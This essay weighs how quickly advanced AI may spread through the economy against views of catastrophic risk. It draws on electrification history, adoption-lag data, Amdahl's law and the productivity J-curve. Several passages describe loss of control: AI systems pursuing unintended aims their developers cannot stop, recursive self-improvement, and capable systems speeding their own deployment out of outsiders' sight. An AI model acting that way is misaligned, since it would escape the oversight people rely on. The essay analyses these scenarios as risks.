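# How Fast Advanced AI Will Spread Through the Economy, and What That Means for Catastrophic Risk

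## The question and its terms

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that most industries come to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Such technologies have tended to change the economy long after their invention. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. People now publicly disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will take as long, and about whether it could cause a catastrophe. Views on the two questions tend to be related. The best-known forecast of slow economic change comes with a fairly calm view of the dangers, while the best-known forecast of rapid change comes with an alarmed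 one.

The American journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), split them apart. Writing in May 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, Thompson noted that economic growth was average and that unemployment was below 5 percent. Even radiologists, whose work had looked easy to automate, were seeing employment and wages rise. So far, then, AI's effects on the economy looked like those of an ordinary general-purpose technology. Its dangers did not look ordinary to him. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), report that he pointed to cyberattacks and biological threats, and to abilities that emerge in AI models without their developers expecting them. He took this to justify "extraordinary"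 regulation, including rules that stop companies from selling products on the grounds that they are too dangerous. (Kapoor and Narayanan complain, fairly, that he left the content of those rules vague.)

We would expect average growth in 2026 whether AI is going to take thirty years to change the economy or is going to change it very quickly once it becomes much more capable than it was that year. Thompson's figures are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by spring 2026, but they don't show which of these longer-term forecasts is right.

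### From a language model to a reorganised law firm

People disagree about AI's speed partly because they are timing different events. In a 2026 *Jotwell* review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, the legal scholar Paul Ohm separates these events with an example from legal practice that is worth extending a little.

An AI company trains a new language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text and produces text. Narayanan and Kapoor call this step *invention*, the development of new methods that improve what AI can do. The model's *capability* is what it can do when someone tests it. If it finds the right precedent for a contract dispute in a test, it has that capability before any lawyer uses it. A software firm then builds a legal research product on top of the model, perhaps with a database of cases and a way to check each citation. This step is *innovation*, the making of products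 that people can use.

*Adoption* is the decision of one person, firm or agency to use a technology. A law firm that buys forty licences for the research product has adopted it. *Diffusion* is the process by which adoption spreads through an economy and deepens, along with the changes in organisations, law and habit that it requires. Ohm's version of the example ends with law firms taking up the tool en masse, but Narayanan and Kapoor mean a longer process. The firm might hire fewer juniors to search case law, stop billing by the hour, and work out with its insurer who is responsible for a mistake in a brief. Courts might have to change their rules. In the keynote lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called this last stage adaptation and said that it takes decades and had not really started even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early.

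*Intensity of use* is how much adopters use a technology, measured, for instance, as a share of their working hours. The forty licences might belong to five lawyers who open the product every day and thirty-five who tried it once. According to Narayanan's 2025 *AI as Normal Technology* slides for the World Bank, about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but their use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Both figures can be accurate, but AI's spread looks much faster if only the first is quoted.

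An AI company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability overnight by adding it to a chatbot they already have. This is deployment, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is not the same as diffusion. As evidence, they report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

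These distinctions can show that forecasts which seem to conflict are compatible. Sarma and colleagues imagine a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right, because the computer scientist is forecasting a capability and the economist is forecasting the economic effects of its diffusion.

### Kinds of harm

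*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but it would not normally count as existential because the survivors could rebuild. Serious harms such as lost jobs and growing inequality fall short of both, so a person can expect AI to cause them while thinking catastrophe very unlikely.

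How the harm comes about matters as much as its size. *Misuse* is harm done by people who use AI to attack others, as when a criminal group uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. *Loss of control* is harm done by AI systems that pursue unintended aims and that their developers and users cannot stop. People who fear loss of control often also expect *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put a 60 percent chance on AI reaching this point by 2028.

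People also differ over what to do about each route. One option is to restrict who can build or obtain powerful AI. Another is to build *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm from any source, adapt and recover. Better-protected hospital computers, for example, help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

### The two essays of April 2025

Two publications, released twelve days apart, shaped the current debate. The first was *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) that the AI Futures Project published online on 3 April. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left in 2024 because he was concerned that the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland, one of his four co-authors, had a record of accurate forecasting. They wrote a detailed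 fictional story of the next few years as their best guess about what might happen. They predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They also thought it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could arrive by the end of the 2020s.

On 15 April Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The timing was a coincidence, but readers have paired the essays ever since. Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expected AI's transformative economic and social effects to take decades, because what they call speed limits slow every step from a new method to a changed economy. They also argued that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy or a technical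 breakthrough, and they recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They described this future as their median outcome but attached no probabilities to it, so it is hard to tell from the essay how likely they consider a far worse outcome.

The normal-technology view does not depend on slow progress in capabilities. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a disappointing new model should not persuade anyone of their view. They also mention Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. By their account, its predictions about the technology proved eerily accurate, but its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded this. It is only one forecast, but it suggests that skill at predicting capabilities does not make someone good at predicting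 what society will do with them.

The two groups have since worked on a joint statement of what they agree on, but the argument was still going in late 2026. That November, *How to Sound Like an Expert in the 5 Biggest AI Debates* (Thompson and Lee, 2026) listed recursive self-improvement and the loss of millions of jobs separately.

### Four combinations

"Slow" here means decades and "fast" means a few years. These terms are useful only with a common starting point, and the sensible one is when the capability in question first exists. Suppose that *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well as they can, and faster and cheaper) arrives in 2036 and remakes the economy by 2040. That is fast counted from 2036, but someone counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would call it slow.

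With speed on one side and danger on the other, there are four positions to hold.

| | Low catastrophic risk | High catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow diffusion (decades)** | Narayanan and Kapoor | Thompson |
| **Fast diffusion (a few years)** | No clear representative | Kokotajlo and colleagues |

Narayanan and Kapoor belong under low risk only with the qualification that, in their view, ordinary measures can keep the danger low but governments have so far neglected them. In their reply to Thompson, they say that they do not expect a smooth transition by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

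Kokotajlo's group firmly holds the opposite view. Scott Alexander, one of the five, answered Narayanan and Kapoor on the group's behalf in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The first thesis he rejects is that advanced AI will diffuse slowly once it exists. He later rejects the thesis that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it, without also giving it the right aims.

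Thompson's place is a little less certain, because he described the economy up to 2026 and Kapoor and Narayanan read him as agreeing with their broader thesis about slow effects on jobs. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes a similar position. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to the truth about the labour market of 2035, but still warns of catastrophe, above all from biological threats.

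A person can consistently expect AI to spread quickly and think the risk of catastrophe is low. They might expect firms to hand over most office work to AI within a few years, for example, and also trust engineers to keep the systems obedient. Narayanan and Kapoor write of AI "boosters" who believe that adoption is already faster than for any earlier technology. Presumably some of them also think the risk is low, but the label concerns speed, so it would be unfair to infer anyone's view of catastrophe from it.

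### When slow diffusion would mean safety

Someone who holds Thompson's position can be consistent, because "AI will spread slowly" implies "AI is not very dangerous" only if the danger comes mainly from wide economic use. People seldom state that premise, though it is plausible for some harms. For example, banks, armies and power companies might all come to depend on AI systems that then fail together. Slow diffusion would delay that harm without necessarily preventing it, and the delay helps if people use the time. But if the worry is that a small group with one capable model could start an epidemic, it hardly matters how widely businesses have adopted AI.

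Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. Their argument about jobs depends on the obstacles between a capability and its economic effect, and they say in their reply to Thompson that an attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how much a society invests in resilience. They had already written in the guide that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one set and reject the other. So although they think Thompson is wrong about the danger, they do not accuse him of inconsistency.

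The guide also says that AI's benefits and risks arrive when someone deploys it, not when someone develops it, which seems to conflict with this. But a single deployment can be enough to do harm, and the guide itself distinguishes deployment from diffusion.

Loss of control is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion. An AI system able to outwit every human institution should also be able to overcome ordinary obstacles to adoption, such as a law firm's purchasing process, and Sarma and colleagues note that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment. Anyone who fears such a system but expects slow diffusion has to explain why it would not spread quickly. The available answer is that capabilities might rise quickly inside an AI company, through recursive self-improvement, before the company had sold the results to anybody. Economic statistics could then look normal until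 a disaster happened. Sarma and colleagues describe this possibility and add that some people find it especially worrying because outsiders would see so little of it.

Narayanan doubts that the story will come true, but he does not treat slow diffusion as a guarantee against it. In the 2026 keynote he said that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, and he gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

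## How past general-purpose technologies spread

People who expect AI to take decades to spread, including Narayanan and Kapoor, rely heavily on the history of electricity. The best-known account is a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, "The Dynamo and the Computer". (A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity.) David wanted to explain why American businesses had bought so many computers but become only slightly more productive. He argued that the same thing had happened with electric motors. Factories used them for about forty years before the big gains came, because those gains depended on rebuilding the factory around the motor.

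### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In an American factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these shafts to shorter ones and then to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafting turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were working, and an engine breakdown could stop the whole factory. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafts and belts, which workers had to keep oiled and tight.

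Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first ran machinery with it the next year. Printers and textile makers adopted it early because motors were clean and turned at a steady speed. But these factories generally put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms this way. This made sense because the owners already had the shafts, and replacing only the engine was a fairly small job. Many big factories had no reason to switch to electric motors at all, since a large steam engine was still cheaper to run in the early 1890s.

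From the later 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. This "group drive" stayed in fashion until the 1920s, when factories switched in large numbers to "unit drive", with a separate motor on each machine. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) describes the benefits of this switch. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could put the machines in the order in which the work passed through them, so materials moved faster and with less carrying back and forth. They could also alter one department without shutting down the others.

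David and Wright attribute the long delay mainly to the old factories. Scrapping a serviceable plant designed for steam or water power rarely paid, so owners added electric motors to the plants they had. Electricity was also fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional utilities brought the price down. The utilities could grow that large partly because political changes had freed them from regulation by individual towns. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants.

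At the end of the 1880s, electric motors supplied less than half a percent of the power that drove American factory machinery. The share was about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, according to David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). David and Wright put it at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

Productivity changed much more abruptly. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing it grew by only 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919, 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, and a little under 2 percent a year from 1929 to 1937. Growth sped up in the 1920s in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Devine's figures show a similar turn in output per unit of capital, which fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in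 the next ten years.

Electricity was only part of the cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then kept it from resuming. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, so employers hired more carefully and tried to get more from each worker. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and this change in the labour market, which they treat as largely independent developments. They have evidence that electricity mattered, because output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most. But it's hard to say how large the gains would have been, or when they would have come, if the labour market hadn't changed. The war may also have delayed the rebuilding of factories.

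The wait was shorter in other countries. Japanese cotton spinners were using electric power by 1903, and by 1930 Japan's switch to electricity was more complete than America's, although it had borrowed all the technology. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of that decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute this to a follower's ability to skip the pioneer's mistakes.

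### The computer and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David reports that American total factor productivity growth fell from about 1.4 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04 percent a year between 1966 and 1989. Some economists thought the statistics were missing the gains, and others thought enthusiasts had oversold the computer. Daniel Sichel pointed out that computers were still too small a part of the country's capital to add much to growth.

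David thought that the gains from computers were real but would take a long time to arrive. Computers provided about half a percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and almost 14 percent in 1990. So the economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as factories had been electrified at the start of the century. Companies were also using computers much as earlier firms had used group drive. They added personal computers to the mainframes they already had, often using them only as terminals, and didn't reorganise the work. Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, about a quarter of a century after the first microprocessor, though David was cautious about claiming that this proved him right.

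Jack Triplett objected that computers were getting cheaper so much faster than electricity had that electricity's history could not be used to predict how long computers would take. David answered partly with price estimates that showed a smaller difference. His better argument was that the price of equipment doesn't determine how quickly a firm can reorganise. If he was right, even very cheap AI could take a long time to change a business that has to change its procedures first.

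### The S-curve

When economists plot the share of firms or people who have adopted a technology against time, they often get an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Zvi Griliches found this shape in 1957 in the spread of hybrid corn across American states. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter in a report by the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), attributes the slow start to caution, as people wait to see how early users get on. Firms also differ, so a machine that already pays for itself in a large factory may not do so in a small one until its price falls.

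The usual equation for the curve is the logistic:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here S is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, t₀ is the moment when half of them have, and k is the speed of adoption. The share is 10 percent when e^(−k(t − t₀)) equals 9, which happens ln(9)/k years before the halfway point. The curve is symmetrical, so the share reaches 90 percent ln(9)/k years after it. Going from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes 2 ln(9)/k years, or about 4.4/k. At k = 0.15 a year that is 29 years, and at k = 0.9 it is 5 years. Much of the disagreement over how quickly AI will spread could be expressed as disagreement over the value of k.

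American factories adopted electric power at close to the slower of these speeds. If we take 100 percent as the ceiling, the rise from 5 percent electric power in 1899 to nearly 80 percent in 1929 implies a k of about 0.14. The estimate changes little over time, from about 0.17 for 1899 to 1904 to 0.14 for 1904 to 1919 and 0.13 for the 1920s. The adoption curve therefore shows no break in 1919, when productivity growth jumped from almost nothing to more than 5 percent a year.

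The curve doesn't show the jump because it measures how widely a technology is used, not how deeply. A horsepower of electric motor counts the same whether it turns the old shafts or sits inside a machine in a redesigned factory. Counts of adopters have the same weakness, as with the law firm's forty licences. Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito reported in 2008 that a technology's path within a country usually stops looking like a logistic curve once intensity of use is included.

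The curve is also hard to forecast with from early data. Far below the halfway point, logistic growth is almost exponential, and that early growth is consistent with nearly any ceiling. Someone who sees adoption double every year can estimate k but can't tell whether a tenth of firms or all of them will eventually adopt the technology.

### How long countries wait

In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), Comin and Hobijn compared the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. This delay, called the *adoption lag*, is measured from a technology's invention anywhere in the world to its first use in a particular country.

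Records of first use are often missing, so the method infers the date from the shape of later growth. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for WIPO, give a simple version of the equation:

y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of a country's output from the technology, or of its stock of the equipment, in year t. The technology's year of invention is τ, and D is the lag. The last term climbs steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so if a country's use is still climbing steeply, the technology probably arrived recently. A country that started early but uses the technology sparingly has a flatter curve at a lower level, which lets the method distinguish a late start from low intensity. The full model also accounts for income, because richer countries buy more of most things.

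Fink and colleagues applied this to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They discarded estimates that were too imprecise or that placed adoption more than ten years before the technology's invention, which left 57 percent of the country-technology pairs. The lag averaged 41 years but varied enormously.

| Technology | Year the clock starts | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
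| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies have clearly tended to arrive sooner after their invention. The lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, which adds up to a fall of two-thirds over a century. The paper's abstract gives lags of 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the detailed results, in which the only technologies from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. It is much closer to the average for all technologies since 1950, which is about 17 years.

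Part of the contrast comes from how the economists dated the inventions. The clock for 3G starts when a Japanese company offered it to the public, and the one for 4G at its commercial launch in Norway. But the clock for solar power starts with a cell at Bell Labs in 1954, and the one for electric vehicles with a General Motors prototype. We would expect a longer lag from a laboratory than from a shop. I don't think dating can explain away the whole trend, since

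 the lag had already fallen from about 50 years for the telegraph and electricity to 14 for personal computers. Physical infrastructure seems to matter as well. Electric vehicles need charging points and grid capacity, while ChatGPT could use the existing internet and had users in virtually every country within days, as WIPO notes.

Fink and colleagues also estimated that developing economies used a technology, on average, about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. The gap had tended to widen for technologies invented before 1990, but they found that it was closing for the newest ones. That last result depends on 2G, 3G and 4G, for which the data count the people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, so it is better evidence of access than of how intensively people use the technologies.

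An adoption lag ends when a country starts to use a technology, but the argument about AI is mostly about what happens afterwards. America's lag for electric power was close to zero, yet its factories took four decades to make good use of it. WIPO cites evidence that spread within a country has also sped up. In a study of 31 electrical household goods in the United States between 1923 and 1996, mid-century products could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation, and by the 1980s that time had roughly halved. But a family can start using a microwave oven without the kind of reorganisation that factories needed to make good use of electric power.

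### Four technologies on one clock

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) try to put AI and its predecessors on a common timeline. For each technology, they look for a breakthrough, a first usable product and a "mass standard", the version that made it commonplace.

| | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and power station, 1879–82 | Power line from Niagara Falls, 1896 | No date given |
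| Computing | Microprocessor, 1971 | First mass-market personal computers, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
| Internet | No date given | Commercial internet, 1995 | No date given |
| AI | AlexNet, an image-recognition system, 2012 | GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

Electricity took fourteen years to go from breakthrough to product, while computing and AI each took about six. Computing and AI then each took about four years to go from product to mass standard, and they are the only two cases with a date for that step. Esposito and Zhang then count adoption from the first usable product. After seven years, 45 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25 percent for computers at the same age and 42 percent for the internet at about six years. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI's spread at work has been fast but not unprecedented.

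This conclusion depends on starting the clock with GPT-2, which hardly anyone used at work. Counting from ChatGPT's release, AI reached 45 percent in about three and a half years, much faster than the internet. The start date for electricity is just as debatable. Motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened, but about twenty years after factories first used them. The electricity figures also count horsepower while the others count people, so the comparison is rough at best. All of these figures measure how widely a technology spread, not whether workers in 2026 were using AI the way the Taftville mill used its motor.

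### Diffusion and national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country rises by spreading general-purpose technologies through its economy more widely than its rivals do, even if others invented them. A common view instead credits inventing the key technologies of the time and dominating the new industries they create. Spreading a technology widely takes decades and depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant ones. Ding's main cases are Britain in the first Industrial Revolution, the United States when it overtook Britain, and Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the late twentieth century.

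The history of electrification partly supports Ding's argument. Japan did very well with a technology it had not invented. American factories benefited from a supply of high-school graduates who, according to David and Wright, could read instructions and get used to a succession of new routines. But wide diffusion was evidently not enough for Britain to match the American surge. British factories caught up with America's in their use of electric power, yet their productivity grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate of the 1920s. Ding's argument is a plausible reading of history, but it can't be much more than that, because it rests on three main cases and so many other things affect national power.

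### How far the analogy goes

Only a few technologies are comparable to AI, and historians have studied even fewer as closely as electricity. Some economists have longer lists, ranging from the waterwheel to the laser, but David and Wright suspect that history has been too short for so many separate revolutions. The lists also have a selection problem, because economists generally call a technology general-purpose after it has changed many industries. The listed technologies therefore can't show how likely a promising new one is to do the same.

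David concluded from the dynamo's history only that it was too early, around 1990, to write off the computer. He did not conclude that a productivity surge had to come, or when, because that depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make. He found that the computer's share of equipment services had grown by 26.4 percent a year, almost exactly the rate at which motors on the factory floor had spread between 1899 and 1914, but he warned that such matches were probably coincidences. We likewise can't infer from the dynamo's history whether a large effect of AI on the economy would come in 2030 or in 2060. The shrinking lags are a reason to expect AI to move faster than electricity did, though they mostly concern how soon a technology arrives.

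AI also differs from every earlier case in that it might help to install itself. Engineers needed decades to work out how to redesign factories around electric motors. An AI system might do some of the equivalent work, and WIPO already credits language models with making technical knowledge easier to find and adapt. How much time this would save depends on what caused the earlier delays. Britain and Japan could copy the American solution and electrified faster, so some of America's delay was time spent learning. If AI can supply that learning, Britain and Japan may be a better guide to its speed than America. But learning was not the only cause of delay. Britain still had to build a grid, and although American engineers were discussing individual motors for machine tools by 1904, many factory owners waited until the 1920s, when replacing their old buildings finally became profitable.

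## Why the economy might absorb AI slowly

Many American factory owners were slow to make good use of electricity because replacing their old buildings didn't pay. A law firm doesn't need a new building to use AI, so a slow spread of AI would need other causes. Narayanan and Kapoor propose *speed limits*, which are factors outside the AI model, such as safety testing, regulation or reorganisation, that delay the economic effects of its capabilities. They argue that better models can't remove most of these limits.

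### The four stages

Narayanan's slides for the World Bank divide the path into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How people measure progress | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Studies comparing people with and without the tool | Gap between capability and reliability; need to learn from real use |
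| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn the tool; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The limits to methods matter least to the argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and they worry that the field is again crowding around one approach. But Narayanan said in July 2026 that AI's capabilities had risen sharply over the previous two years, so crowding can't have slowed progress much.

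The limits on what AI products can do matter more. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because each request has a right answer. Preparing a court filing is harder to test because it has no single right answer, but automating it would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor think this pattern is general and that benchmarks consistently make AI look more useful than it is.

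A product also has to be reliable. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as finding and booking a flight. Suppose an agent completes 70 percent of the tasks in a test. If it succeeds every time on seven out of ten kinds of task, a company could give it those seven. If it fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time on every kind, a company could hardly use it for any of them without supervision. Narayanan said in the 2026 keynote that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two agents.

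*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability in this sense into four parts, taken from safety engineering. An agent should behave the same way each time, cope when conditions change, recognise when it is likely to fail, and avoid failures that do serious damage. Narayanan's team measured these in models that three leading companies released over about two years. Reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points, while capability rose sharply.

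Developers often need to put AI systems to real use to close this gap. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and collect more useful data. But this took over two decades, because developers could safely expand testing only a little at each step. An agent that learned to book travel by trial and error would endanger nobody, but it would waste a lot of customers' money. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so AI systems may have to learn it separately in each one. Privacy concerns can stop organisations from sharing the data that would speed this up.

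Once a useful product exists, people have to learn where it helps and where it fails. Organisations and governments then have to make changes that no user can make alone. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the disadvantages are enormous and increasingly obvious. They think institutional changes are much less predictable than the habits of individual users.

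### Predicting crime and sepsis

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about high-stakes work comes from a list of about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals. For example, courts predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and welfare agencies predict whether a child is in danger. Most of these organisations still used decades-old statistical methods, usually a simple formula based on a few hand-picked facts about the person, and hardly any used modern AI. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, since testers find it hard to anticipate how a complicated model will fail.

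Another reason may be that chance tightly limits how well anyone can predict many human affairs, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think. If so, a newer method might not predict crime much better than an old formula, and a court that kept the formula would lose very little. The list would then be weaker evidence of how slowly organisations adopt AI that is clearly better.

Their best-known example of a safety failure is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a medical-records software company, built the tool and found it accurate in internal tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool could partly rely on doctors having spotted the sepsis first, which made it look better than it was.

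An independent evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which Mayo Clinic Platform quotes, covered 38,455 hospital patients. The tool missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, 67 percent of all those who had it. It also raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 18 percent of those studied. These figures imply that only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors had good reason to start ignoring its alerts.

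This shows that an AI product can do much worse in use than in testing, but it is poor evidence that safety concerns slow adoption. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, 170 hospitals and other care providers had adopted the tool since 2017. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, did not have to review it first. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the essay that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, even where regulation was absent. Whether or not 170 providers in a few years counts as rapid, the tool clearly spread before anyone had shown that it worked.

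The benefits did come more slowly. In December 2022 two San Diego hospitals began using a different sepsis tool, and researchers linked it to a 1.9 percentage point fall in the death rate among sepsis patients. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) reports that this is about 60 lives a year. The study was not randomised, and hospitals that look harder for sepsis can find milder cases, which makes the death rate look lower. But if the result is right, the first tool's problem was mostly its quality, and a better product could overcome it without much change in how hospitals work.

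### Bottlenecks

A *bottleneck* is the part of a process that has not been sped up and so limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI makes 60 percent of it ten times faster but leaves the other 40 percent alone. The job now takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours, so it runs about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 40 hours, so it can never run more than 2.5 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

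1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

Narayanan applies the same reasoning to software engineering, which he divides into three layers: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and fitting it into customers' systems. He estimates that writing and debugging were about a third of the work before AI. If so, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times faster. He adds that the other two layers may be growing, partly because someone still has to understand the code well enough to be accountable for it.

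The economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about the whole economy. A desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that remain for humans, such as deciding which hypothesis the computer should test, "weak links". He thinks economic growth could well accelerate, but only after AI and robots can do the vast majority of these tasks. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones readily accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly, so his argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down.

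An economy has a little more freedom than the 100-hour job, because people can buy more of whatever has become cheap. Economists measure this freedom with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is zero if people need every task in fixed proportions. In a standard model with σ below 1, if AI makes tasks that account for a share p of costs almost free, output per worker can grow by a factor of at most

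(1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ))

With p at 60 percent, the ceiling is 2.5 when σ is zero, as before. It rises to about 3.1 when σ is 0.2 and about 6.3 when σ is 0.5.

Jones uses a value of 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical reply to him. He also estimates from a century of data that machines take over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, automating half of what is left would take about 35 years. Jones and Tonetti present the formal model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) and describe their numbers as preliminary.

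The reply is about how general AI will become, and it accepts that weak links limit growth. Earlier machines each did a narrow set of tasks, so inventors had to deal with the weak links one at a time. AI that could learn almost any task might deal with many of them at once, and the elasticity would then matter much less. This seems to me the right point to challenge, because the arithmetic is sound but the 40 percent of work left over is an assumption. If AI also took over half of that work, the maximum speedup for the 100-hour job would rise from 2.5 times to 5 times.

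### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make a useful technology look useless for a while. Suppose a firm of 100 people adopts AI and has ten of them spend a year redesigning its procedures. If sales fall by a tenth while payroll stays the same, the firm's measured productivity also falls by a tenth. The ten employees have produced something valuable, a better way of working, but national statistics largely leave it out. When the new procedures later raise sales, they do so without any visible new investment, so productivity seems to grow faster than it really does.

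Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned this idea into a model. They named it after the shape of the error in measured productivity, which first dips and later climbs. Statisticians calculate productivity growth as a remainder:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Failing to measure some of the firm's output or accumulated capital causes an error in the remainder. In the model, a firm also has to give up more and more output the faster it invests, so it can't avoid the delay by reorganising everything at once.

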